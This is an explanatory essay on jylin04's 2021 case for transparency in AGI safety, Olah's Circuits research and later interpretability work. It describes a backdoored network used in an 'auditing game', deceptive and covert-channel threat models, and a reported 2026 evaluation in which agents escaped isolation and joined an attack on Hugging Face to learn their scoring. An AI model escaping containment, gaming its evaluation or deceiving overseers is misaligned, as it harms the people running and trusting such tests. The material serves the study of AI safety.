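# jylin04's "Transparency and AGI Safety" and the Case for Interpretability

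## Chris Olah's views and the Circuits research, 2019 to 2020

"Transparency and AGI safety" is an essay about whether people can make very capable AI safer by understanding what goes on inside it. A user called jylin04 published it on 11 January 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing AI risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means an AI system that can do anything a human can do. The essay gives four reasons for safety researchers to care about the insides of AI systems, then reviews Circuits, a research programme at the company OpenAI, and suggests next steps for it. jylin04 was new to the subject, and told a commenter who asked about the post's purpose that the main goal had been to convince themselves and organise their own thoughts, and that the review seemed worth posting once it was written.

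jylin04 uses "transparency" to mean understanding exactly how an AI system works by following its internal processes. The wider field of interpretability also includes after-the-fact explanations, which are plausible accounts of why a system might have produced a given output. jylin04 thinks these explanations help people trust and adopt AI products but do little for safety. A plausible account can be wrong about the process behind an output, and that process determines what the system will do in untested situations.

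The systems in question are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. In the networks that the Circuits researchers studied, each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. It passes on the total if that is positive and passes on zero otherwise:

activation = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

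Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. An earlier neuron excites a later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight. An automatic training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data. In an image classifier, engineers attach a label such as "beagle" to each neuron in the last layer. Neurons in earlier layers have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they respond to.

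A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Sometimes a single neuron corresponds to a feature, but in general a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a group of features, joined by weights, that carries out a recognisable computation.

### Olah's case for looking inside

The Circuits research came from OpenAI's Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, who had done similar work at Google Brain for several years. Olah had thought a good deal about AI safety but had written little of it down. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, wrote up Olah's views after long exchanges with him. Hubinger warned in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) that everything in the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah replied in the comments that it was "a pretty accurate description"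 of his views. He gave much of the credit to his colleagues and to the community around Distill, an online journal he had founded for this style of research.

Hubinger lists four benefits in Olah's order of importance, with auditing first. Before releasing a system, its developers could examine it with every interpretability tool they have, and if they found that it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and train another. Hubinger and jylin04 both call this a mulligan, golf's term for a second try at a bad shot. It works only if the system is not actively deceiving the tools.

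Olah also wanted audits to find problems reliably instead of by luck, and his team was measuring its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the cases it gets wrong. Seeing those cases could let the researcher find the flaw without understanding anything about the inside of the network. Hubinger reported no results, and Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post on the same site about a year later, was still asking how the auditors had done.

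Machine-learning researchers mostly improved their systems by trying many things and keeping whatever raised benchmark scores. Olah also hoped for more deliberate design, in which people who understood why a model worked could improve it on purpose and foresee where it would fail. He expected attitudes to change too. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may see nothing to worry about in a bigger pile, but someone who has watched an engineer analyse a structure will notice when the analysis is missing.

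Interpretability could also become part of training. Developers normally reward a model for its output, but with good enough tools they could reward or penalise how it reached that output. Olah and his co-authors had already recognised the danger that a model trained this way may look right only when examined with those tools. The Clarity team was meanwhile working on "model diffing", a systematic way to compare two models concept by concept, which an overseer could use to track how a model changes during training.

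Olah had the lowest hopes for "microscope AI", a term coined by his colleague Nick Cammarata. Developers would train a model purely to predict data, then examine its internals to find out what it had learned. People would act on that knowledge themselves, instead of building an agent to act in the world. Olah compared this with Google Translate, which gives an ordinary user translations, whereas a microscope would give a linguist access to all the knowledge of language implicit in the program. He agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes.

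The commenter Ofer pointed out that a microscope still has to come out of some training process, so the training itself would have to be safe before anyone could use the microscope. Filan suggested the board game Go as a test. Go programs stronger than AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that had beaten the best human players, had been freely available for a couple of years. Players had learned a lot from the programs' moves and from their estimates of who was winning, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything about Go by looking at the programs' internals. He did not know whether this was for lack of trying.

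All of this assumes that people will still be able to read networks as they become more capable. Olah believed that with enough work researchers could turn a network into something like human-readable computer code, though it might be as long as the code of the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. Gabriel Goh, another member of the team, wrote in the comments that success would mean producing a readable version that could replace the original network without affecting its accuracy.

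Olah used a curve to describe how interpretability would change as models became more capable. It starts high because very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, is a short list of coefficients. The curve then drops. Olah's theory was that middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. Stronger models have crisper concepts, so the curve climbs again until roughly human-level performance. Past that point it falls, because the concepts stay crisp but become alien to people. Olah told a commenter that he expected models in this last stretch to have extremely useful abstractions that take people more and more effort to understand. Hubinger suspected that the final fall might not happen if the human inspector had help from AI.

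There was little evidence for the curve. Hubinger's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. Filan did not consider this strong evidence. He argued that it is hard to reason confidently about a network's apparently human concepts until somebody shows how the network constructs them. He also noted that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover from the network's connections, as neuroscientists find with human brains.

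Another worry is that people who understand AI better will build more powerful AI sooner. Olah conceded that this probably happens, but bet that the good would outweigh the harm. His argument depends on whether deliberate design can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. If it can, capabilities will advance faster, but the whole field will also move to building systems it understands, which Olah expected to help safety a great deal. If it can't, capabilities will speed up little, and auditing will still be useful.

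In the comments, Olah gave a reason to think the second case was closer to the truth at the time. His team had found a cluster of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature, and concluded that adding neurons there might help the model. Meanwhile, someone else had added a lot of layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

The commenter Raemon described a case that the bet leaves out, in which opaque methods can never reach general intelligence, but half-understood designs can reach it without being reliable enough to be safe. Hubinger answered that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods can evidently reach it. That is a fair reply to the strong form of the objection, but it doesn't address the weaker concern that partial understanding might speed up the development of powerful AI more than it improves safety.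 Hubinger granted that developing AI through more understandable methods could take either less time or more.

### The Circuits method

The Clarity team mainly studied InceptionV1, a network with around 10,000 neurons. It was trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. jylin04 describes the team's procedure in three steps.

Researchers begin by gathering, for every neuron, the training images that make it fire most strongly. They also run "feature visualization", which starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels to make the neuron fire more. OpenAI published both kinds of image for a selection of vision models on its OpenAI Microscope website.

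They then look for groups of closely connected neurons and guess what each group computes. In practice a person did this by hand, picking an interesting neuron and examining which neurons in earlier layers fed into it. jylin04 was surprised that this step was feasible at all, at least some of the time and in the models studied so far.

Finally, they test the guess, and according to jylin04 most of the effort had gone into this step. For a single neuron, the obvious test is to show it far more images than the few that suggested the idea. The approach comes from visual neuroscience, but researchers can quickly run a huge number of examples through an artificial network.

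One of jylin04's examples is mixed3a:222, a channel, which means one neuron repeated at every position across the image. Its feature visualizations have no colour, and the ImageNet photographs that activate it most are black and white. The neurons in the previous layer with the largest weights to it respond to brightly coloured images, and those weights are negative. So the guess is that the network computes something like "black and white = not (colour 1 or colour 2 or …)".

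An example with invented numbers, not taken from InceptionV1, shows how negative weights can do this. Suppose the detector has a bias of 1 and receives input from red, blue and green detectors through weights of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.9.

| Image | Red | Blue | Green | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white portrait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Old print with a bluish cast | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
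| Red poppy | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Faint red and faint blue | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

The detector fires when no colour is present, because nothing inhibits it. A single strong colour is enough to stop it from firing, which is why the formula uses "or". The formula is only approximate because the effects of faint colours add up. In the last row, either faint colour alone would leave the detector firing, but the two together stop it. A real circuit also has many small weights that such a formula ignores.

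Excitation can also combine simple features into more complex ones. Deeper in InceptionV1, a neuron that responds to cars gets strong positive input from a neuron that responds to wheels and another that responds to windows. The car neuron fires when the wheels are at the bottom of its patch of the image and the windows are at the top.

### Three claims and a test on curves

The team's general statement appeared in Distill in March 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims, which they called speculative:

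1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

They compared these with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong. The three claims about networks also had unequal support. For features, the team had thousands of hours of work on individual neurons, though it admitted that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. For circuits, it had a handful of worked examples. In one, which spans several layers, the network detects dogs' heads facing left and right along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the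 two in neurons that respond to either.

Olah and colleagues offered only what they called anecdotal evidence for the third claim, universality. A couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, had appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and other vision networks, including some trained on a different set of photographs. jylin04 limits the claim to models with qualitatively similar training data. The Clarity team thought that if universality were false, Circuits research could continue, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these did not change every year.

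Many researchers doubted even the first claim, suspecting that a supposed "ear detector" was really responding to some texture or pattern that tends to occur with ears. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) addressed this doubt by studying a feature simple enough to test thoroughly. They studied a family of ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to respond to curves facing a particular way, and examined one, labelled 3b:379, in the most detail.

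Feature visualization always produced curves, even when the researchers changed the procedure to favour variety. This is evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire, because the procedure adds to the image only what makes the neuron fire more. Photographs were harder to interpret. Many of those that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The team traced the neuron's activation back through the weights to the previous layer and found that the curves in the image were responsible.

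Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and images with no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each image. The categories separated cleanly by activation, and when the neuron fired strongly there was almost always a curve. The results were less clear when it fired weakly, which is far more common. When the team weighted each activation by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and they found faint curves in some images that Cammarata had marked as having none. Still, the 55 per cent figure makes a second, unnoticed function more plausible than the clean result at high activations would suggest.

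In more controlled tests, the experimenters rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As that neuron's response faded, the next member of the family began to fire. They also drew artificial curves. Some raised 3b:379's response to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles excited it less than rounded shapes did. However, barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

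As the strictest test, Olah and colleagues built the detector from scratch. They reported that they set the weights by hand, following their theory of how the circuit works, and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later gave the detailed account, which jylin04 could mention only as forthcoming.

Even in this orderly part of the network, some labels were a matter of judgement. One neuron in the next layer looked like a curve detector with odd secondary responses, until the photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The work was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues had expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, although they said the basics had been clear at first glance.

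## The post's four reasons for transparency and the replies they drew

Before reviewing the Circuits research, *Transparency and AGI safety* gives four reasons why people who worry about AGI should care about transparency. jylin04 thinks AGI is fairly likely to go well without special effort, so the case doesn't depend on expecting disaster. Transparency might improve forecasts of when AGI will arrive, seems necessary for aligning a system that has goals of its own, could in principle keep a dangerous system under control, and would have some uses even if AI turned out to be safe. Rohin Shah, who was summarising the post for a newsletter on AI alignment, and Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied at length.

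### Forecasting when AGI will arrive

Forecasts matter to jylin04 because they affect how much to spend on safety research now. The further off AGI is, the less today's research is likely to help with it.

Some prominent forecasts at the time were based on estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when developers would have that much. jylin04 objects that these forecasts assume that existing algorithms and the data likely to be available would produce such a system with enough computation.

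jylin04 presents one argument for that assumption as a strawman. It uses the universal approximation theorem, which says roughly that a large enough neural network with the right weights can approximate any reasonable function from inputs to outputs. If a capability is such a function, then some network has it, and more computing power lets developers search more networks.

But a capable network may exist without training ever finding it. Training starts from one setting of the weights, usually random, and takes many small steps that each reduce the error on the training data. jylin04 compares this to a ball rolling across a landscape. The data shape the landscape, the initial weights fix where the ball starts, and the ball settles in a valley it happens to reach. There may be a much deeper valley that the ball never reaches from any ordinary starting point. The human brain shows that some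 network can learn a university subject from lecture videos, but networks enough like a brain to do so could be extremely rare. In that case, developers might have to take the right starting point from neuroscience.

The difficulty could also lie in the data. According to what jylin04 calls the "hard paths" hypothesis, only a narrow range of training sequences leads to advanced abilities. For example, a model might learn to solve maths-contest problems reliably only if it can already do arithmetic perfectly, while other models given the same problems get stuck. If reasoning, planning and efficient learning also depend on the right training sequence, developers may need a curriculum that nobody yet knows. They might have to find it automatically, through a kind of artificial evolution in which agents compete in a rich simulated world. This could take much longer than a forecast based on computing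 power suggests. jylin04 hoped that understanding the insides of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would help people judge whether learning to predict text could lead to AGI by itself.

Shah found this the least convincing of the four reasons. To improve forecasts, he would first refine the estimates that go into them, such as those in a draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. jylin04 asked whether he accepted the report's assumption that 2020 methods, with ordinary improvements, would scale up to strong AI. He did, though he was less sure that computing power would be the bottleneck. He said performance had been improving very predictably, and he knew of no compelling reason for it to stop. Larger models might still acquire causal reasoning or abstraction, which people often pointed out were missing.

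Shimi objected that the argument supports every kind of research into how trained networks work, including mathematical theory, and so gives no special reason to choose transparency. He was right, and mathematical theory is a serious alternative. In an interview with the AI company Imbue, the researcher Jamie Simon describes "learning mechanics", a proposed physics of deep learning that deals with the training process itself. He contrasts it with research on circuits, which he likens to biology. A theory of training seems the more direct way to learn which starting points and datasets lead to which outcomes. jylin04 later summarized one mathematical theory of neural networks, and the theory's originators endorsed the summary.

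Events since 2021 have mostly favoured Shah. Developers start language models from random weights, train them to predict text, and then train them further on tasks and human feedback. The resulting models can do hours of skilled work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they would take a person. The technology news site eWeek reported in July 2026 that METR's figure for one OpenAI model that June was 11.3 hours if attempts at cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

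Developers got this far without simulating evolution, which is strong evidence against the more demanding versions of the hard-paths hypothesis. A weaker version is still plausible, since developers do train models in stages and the later stages build on what the model learned from text. But they found that order without first understanding how the models work internally.

Transparency research seems to have done little to settle the question. Developers learned what larger models could do by building and testing them. Forecasters still rely mainly on measured performance, which is much closer to Shah's approach than to jylin04's. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, for example, starts from the observation that, if recent trends continue, AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade.

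### Inner alignment and the argument by elimination

jylin04 compares an AGI with its own goals to an alien. Sharing the world with more intelligent aliens sounds dangerous, but people would be designing these ones and might be able to make them less so. Alignment means getting such a system to do what people want. Control, in the post's sense, is the stopgap of keeping a misaligned system from doing harm, for instance by being able to switch it off.

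Alignment has two parts in the usual machine-learning account. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that would, in theory, make the system do what its designers intend. Inner alignment means making sure the system keeps pursuing that objective in situations that differ from its training.

Suppose engineers reward a warehouse robot for putting fragile parcels on the shelf marked "fragile", and in every training warehouse that shelf is red. The reward is correct, so there is no outer alignment problem. But the robot may have learned to look for red shelves. It would then earn full reward throughout training but put glassware on the wrong shelf in a warehouse where the red shelf holds paint.

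jylin04 also offers a second division, based on a thought experiment in which developers evolve highly intelligent agents inside a simulation and then want useful work from them. They could put a whole agent into a robot body, which jylin04 calls an "alien in a box". They would then have to get it to understand what people want, and also to care about it. Or they could extract only the parts that think, leave behind any drives the agent had acquired, and retrain those parts on a new task. Shah asked why anyone should assume that thinking and motivation come apart so neatly. jylin04 replied that this was simply an assumption of the toy model, suggested by a theory that the human neocortex learns under the guidance of older parts of the brain. Shah accepted it as an aid to intuition but did not expect the separation to work in practice.

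jylin04 argues that, on either division, much of the danger comes from behaviour that nobody specified. This behaviour arises when a complicated system interacts with its training data, so designers cannot rule it out by reasoning from the specification alone.

jylin04 knew of three ideas for dealing with this. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the system misbehave and then train it not to. They cannot guarantee in advance that they will find every such input. In verification, they prove mathematically that the system behaves acceptably on all inputs of some kind, which requires an exact description of those inputs. That may be possible for a small controller with a few sensors, but it is hard to imagine for a system that can meet almost anything in the world. The remaining idea is transparency. So jylin04 concludes that people will need to understand something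 about the system's internal thinking.

jylin04 admits that this is no proof and calls it a failure of imagination, inviting readers to suggest other ideas. As a check, jylin04 turned to Hubinger's review of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. By jylin04's reading, every proposal needed either good enough interpretability or myopia to achieve inner alignment, sometimes along with adversarial training. A myopic system cares only about its immediate task and ignores later consequences.

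Myopia is an alternative to transparency, so the check supports a narrower claim than the one jylin04 set out to test. jylin04 avoids this problem by classing sufficiently myopic systems as non-agents and discussing them separately. That is consistent, but it means the argument that transparency is necessary applies only if developers build agents that plan ahead.

Shah and Shimi both accepted this reason, though Shimi thought jylin04 had dismissed verification too quickly. He suggested that researchers might prove that the program itself has some property, such as myopia or a low degree of goal-directedness, instead of proving something about every possible input and output. They would still need transparency to work out what such a property looks like in a neural network. jylin04 thought that transparency would then be the main part of the approach and that the remaining disagreement was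 about terminology. Shimi answered that transparency is "totally unable to prove anything", and that proof was a large part of his proposal.

I think this is more than a matter of words.

The post rules out adversarial training because it cannot guarantee that it will catch every failure, but transparency as researchers practised it in 2021 could not guarantee this either. Even months of work on curve detectors left much of the neurons' weaker activity unexplained. If an agent must be safe in every situation it could meet, the argument by elimination rules out all three ideas. A lower standard would make adversarial training an option again, and the argument for transparency would then be that it can catch failures that testing misses.

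jylin04 asked why more people weren't working on transparency if they agreed that it was necessary. Shimi put it down partly to personal fit, and partly to the fact that transparency is of limited use until alignment researchers know what to look for.

### Exact transparency as a means of control

The third reason is an extreme version of Olah's idea of auditing a model before release. With what jylin04 calls exact transparency, people could recover all of a network's knowledge from its weights. They might find that an AI built to run a paperclip factory had been learning about biological weapons, and decide not to put it in charge of the factory.

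jylin04 added that because learning is gradual, overseers could watch a model during training and discard it while it was still acquiring a dangerous ability. This could be the basis of a solution to AI risk that is complete in theory, "if perhaps impractical". jylin04 had not worked out the rest of the solution, but guessed that it would combine existing methods for outer alignment with other AI systems that monitor the model continuously. The main obstacle was that nobody was anywhere near achieving exact transparency.

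Shah's summary of this reason went further than the post, saying that a good solution to transparency would be "sufficient" for safety, since people could at least notice misaligned systems and choose not to deploy them. jylin04 agreed with his summary as a whole, but the post itself claims only an incomplete solution in principle. The difference matters because noticing that a model is dangerous doesn't tell anyone how to build a safe one. Developers who discard one model after another may never get one they can use, and a competitor may deploy the discarded models.

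Shimi raised a different problem. A paperclip-making AI might be very good at its job and think of a catastrophic plan only after its developers deploy it, so it would have nothing to hide when they inspect it beforehand.

jylin04 replied that the example assumed frozen weights, meaning that the model stops learning before deployment. Intelligence is the ability to acquire new capabilities, and jylin04 distinguished this from the capabilities a system already has. However intelligent it is, a frozen model can reason only with the knowledge in its weights. If they contain nothing about biological weapons, it should not suddenly start making plans that involve them. For a model that keeps learning, overseers could monitor it in real time.

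In the last reply of the exchange, Shimi conceded that he had in mind a model that keeps learning, but he still expected trouble from a frozen one. A frozen model might have no feature for biological weapons, yet have all the pieces needed to devise such a weapon, joined by local rules that don't look like a plan for anything.

Shimi had the stronger argument. A chess program's weights stay fixed during a game, but by searching through possible moves it finds combinations that nobody could have read from those weights. A frozen language model can also follow a new procedure described in a document it is given, because its activations carry new information even though its weights don't change. An inspector would therefore have to work out everything the model could derive from the information in its weights and any later input. Another commenter suspected that this kind of problem is hard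 in general, comparing it to Sudoku, where the possibilities depend on combinations of squares spread across the grid. It is more practical to monitor frozen models while they run, as jylin04 had already suggested for models that keep learning.

### If AI goes well by default

Transparency might still be worth studying even if advanced AI turned out to be safe without special effort. jylin04 suggests that it could make today's narrower systems safer to use, help people decide which causes to support by improving forecasts, and give newcomers experience in a young science that is likely to grow. jylin04 considers these much weaker motives than preventing a catastrophe. Shah agreed that transparency would still be useful, but for another reason. Even if AI systems sincerely try to help their users, society has to govern them, and transparency could help give people a right to an explanation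 of decisions that affect them.

jylin04 gives much more space to why AI might go well by default, in a part of the post that jylin04 called a first draft and hesitated to include. The argument depends on an unusual definition. For this purpose, AGI is AI that can outperform people at generating insights into technical AI safety research, for instance by proposing new research programmes that turn out to be fruitful. Shimi noted that the definition should require a high enough proportion of good ideas, since a program that printed every permutation of some sentences about AGI would probably hit on a few.

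Classic arguments for AI risk assume that the AI is an agent pursuing goals. jylin04 could not find an agreed definition of an agent, and proposed the number of different high-level actions a system can take as a partial measure of agency. AlphaGo pursues a goal, but it can only place stones on a board, and its goal doesn't extend past the end of the game.

Restricting a system's outputs is not enough to limit its actions. In old stories about AI risk, a confined AI uses a narrow channel to send an accomplice the recipe for a dangerous DNA sequence in Morse code. AlphaGo doesn't hide DNA sequences in its moves, jylin04 argues, because nothing in its training rewards that. Training also changes a system in small steps, so the system tends to acquire only abilities close to those it already has. A system that didn't know people existed would not try to master human psychology, even if that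 would help it achieve its goals.

jylin04 reasons from this that the first AGI may be safe. Companies have an incentive to build the simplest system that does a job, and a system that does theoretical research may only need to write text in an offline word processor. Much safety research, including transparency, requires no deep knowledge of people, so training a system to do it need not reward deceiving them. If such a research tool arrives before any dangerous agent, it might make sense to leave some of today's safety work for later.

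Shah thought the argument depended too much on the definition. Even if the first powerful research assistant handled only text, developers could be deploying other kinds of AI at the same time. jylin04 agreed that this was a weak point but thought a research assistant might still come first, because research seemed narrower than a task like running a company and its training data of papers and books seemed better defined. The assistant would have to come early enough for people to put its insights into practice. Shah doubted that papers and books would suffice, because a model that imitates them is limited by what human scientists can do and cannot run experiments.

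He also saw an obvious way for language models to become deceptive. If developers train a model to produce answers that people like, they reward it for being convincing, whether or not it is right. jylin04 accepted this and made a weaker claim, that nothing would push language models towards catastrophic deception. Shah was not convinced but called the position defensible.

Shimi was more alarmed, and called an AI that does AI safety research "properly terrifying". Nobody has a reliable measure of good safety research, so training might favour proposals that look sensible but don't work, and people might then build more powerful systems on them. He also pointed out that the AI would have to write clearly, which requires a good model of its readers. jylin04 answered that new ideas build on old ones, so an AI trained on papers about transparency would probably begin by writing about neurons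 and weights, and people could assess a clever idea in those terms even if they couldn't have thought of it. Shimi found that reasonable, but it doesn't fully address his worry, since people can understand a proposal and still miss its flaw.

The last commenter objected that even if the first AGI only answers questions, someone will ask it for the code of an AI that will make them rich, or feed it a robot's sensor readings and use its answers to drive the motors.

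By 2026 developers were running language models as agents, much as this commenter had expected. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an OpenAI security evaluation that July in which about 1,200 agents were meant to be isolated from one another. They communicated anyway through a shared software store, using only the permissions needed to install packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored their work, so neither narrow channels nor training for a limited task had contained them.

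## The obstacles to understanding larger models, and what later research found

Most of the Clarity team's detailed results came from one medium-sized image classifier, and jylin04 saw three obstacles to repeating them on larger models. Labelling every neuron would take too much work, the method works only on networks with a modular structure, and the labels are subjective. The Clarity team already knew about these problems, but the post added research suggestions, several of which other people have since tried in some form.

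### The cost of labelling neurons

The first step of the Circuits method measures every neuron on every training image, so a network with ten times as many neurons and ten times as much training data needs a hundred times as many measurements, and somebody then has to look at the results. Figures in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), imply that the largest of Google's Gemma 3 language models has about 1.3 million neurons, more than a hundred times as many as InceptionV1.

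jylin04 proposed working in the opposite order. Researchers would start by finding modules, which are groups of neurons with strong connections to one another. They would then feed the network sample inputs and watch which modules became active, much as neuroscientists use brain scans to see which regions respond to a task. Only then would they label individual neurons, and only in the most active modules. The drawback is that a module also has many small weights connecting it to the rest of the network, and this procedure could miss their combined effect.

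Researchers later reduced the work of labeling more directly by having language models write the labels. In OpenAI's 2023 method, a language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short explanation, such as "mentions of trains". A model that sees only the explanation then predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each word of a passage, and the explanation is scored by how well the predictions match the real activations. This simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use quicker tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes such tests, including one in which a judge model sees passages with some words marked and uses the explanation to decide which passages are marked correctly.

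Nick Cammarata, the former Clarity researcher who started the OpenAI project, recalled in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the project found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers could now look for an explanation of what each neuron did, but for most neurons they found no good one.

### Modularity and superposition

Modularity, as jylin04 used the term, means that a network computes a particular capability or idea in one place. The Circuits method depends on this. If every neuron had responded equally to every image, researchers would not have known which ones to study, and if each neuron had been randomly connected to all the others, they could not have picked out a circuit. Trained networks turned out to have some modularity without anyone designing it.

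jylin04 conjectured that stronger systems might have more of it. On the scales that matter to people, the world consists of distinct things made out of smaller things, and a mind that represents it in that way should be better at achieving its goals. This resembles the rising part of Olah's curve, where more capable models have crisper concepts.

To measure how self-contained a circuit is, jylin04 suggested deleting parts of the network. If researchers deleted the colour detectors that inhibit InceptionV1's black-and-white detector and the detector still picked out black-and-white images, the many small weights must account for much of its behaviour. They could also delete the whole black-and-white circuit and then retrain the network to separate black-and-white photographs from colour ones. If the network learned this as easily as before, it must have held the same information somewhere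 else. The idea came from Olah, who had done a similar experiment with curve detectors.

The post also recommended trying the method on other kinds of network, and language models soon became the main test. These models use an architecture called the transformer, which handles text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the rest comes from a block of neurons called an MLP.

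Many of these neurons seemed to have no single meaning, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, have to represent three features. Each feature gets a direction at 120 degrees to the other two. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching component of the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

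| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The network recovers each feature correctly when it occurs alone, but recovers A and B at half strength when they occur together. If A and B rarely occur together, the network has gained a third feature with almost no loss of accuracy. But neither neuron can be interpreted by itself. Neuron 1, for example, is positive for A and negative for both B and C.

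One response would be to train networks without superposition, which is close to jylin04's suggestion of making networks more modular. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing so few neurons to be active at once that superposition was impossible, but the neurons still had mixed meanings.

They explain why using a model with a single neuron that can only be on or off. The input always has one of four equally likely features, and each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model cannot tell the other three apart, and its average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has two possibilities left, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features. Researchers have also trained small models with very few connections, but *An Ambitious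 Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in favour of such work, concedes that this approach cannot itself scale to the most capable models. It hopes that small, readable models will reveal patterns that also appear in large ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues concluded that it was better to untangle a network after training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rewrite the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Given the layer's activations x, it first computes a strength for every feature i:

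fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

It then adds up the features' directions, written d, in proportion to their strengths, which gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original activations:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The autoencoder learns the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ by minimising

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The term in brackets penalizes the total strength of the active features, and researchers choose λ to set how much it counts. The example with three features shows why the penalty is necessary. The directions of A, B and C add up to zero, so "A at strength 1" and "A at 6, B at 5 and C at 5" describe the same activations. The penalty is smaller for the first description, so training favors it.

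Bricken and colleagues applied this to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations. In the one they studied most closely, which had 4,096 features, separate features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, web requests and Hebrew. A human judge who did not know which were which rated features much more interpretable than neurons, and artificially switching on a feature changed the model's output predictably. Anthropic, where the team worked, thought the next main obstacle was engineering, not science.

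By 2024 several groups were training dictionaries for larger models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used learned features to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model processes a particular prompt and produces an output. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good graph would show features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which then help to produce "Austin". This is like tracing a car detector in a vision model back to wheels and windows, though each graph covers only one prompt.

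Such graphs are only as good as their features, and autoencoders lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires replacing activations in several layers at once, which may worsen the predictions further.

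Bushnaq thought that many people had missed this because of how papers reported the loss. A common score compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activations. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's prediction error is 2.0, and that it rises to 10.0 without the activations and to 2.4 with the reconstruction. A paper could describe this as 95 per cent recovery, even though lowering the error from 2.4 to 2.0 by ordinary training might take much more computing power. The researcher Leo Gao replied that the usual score gives misleadingly high numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed with Bushnaq, but said that errors are hard to convert into computing power and that nobody knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

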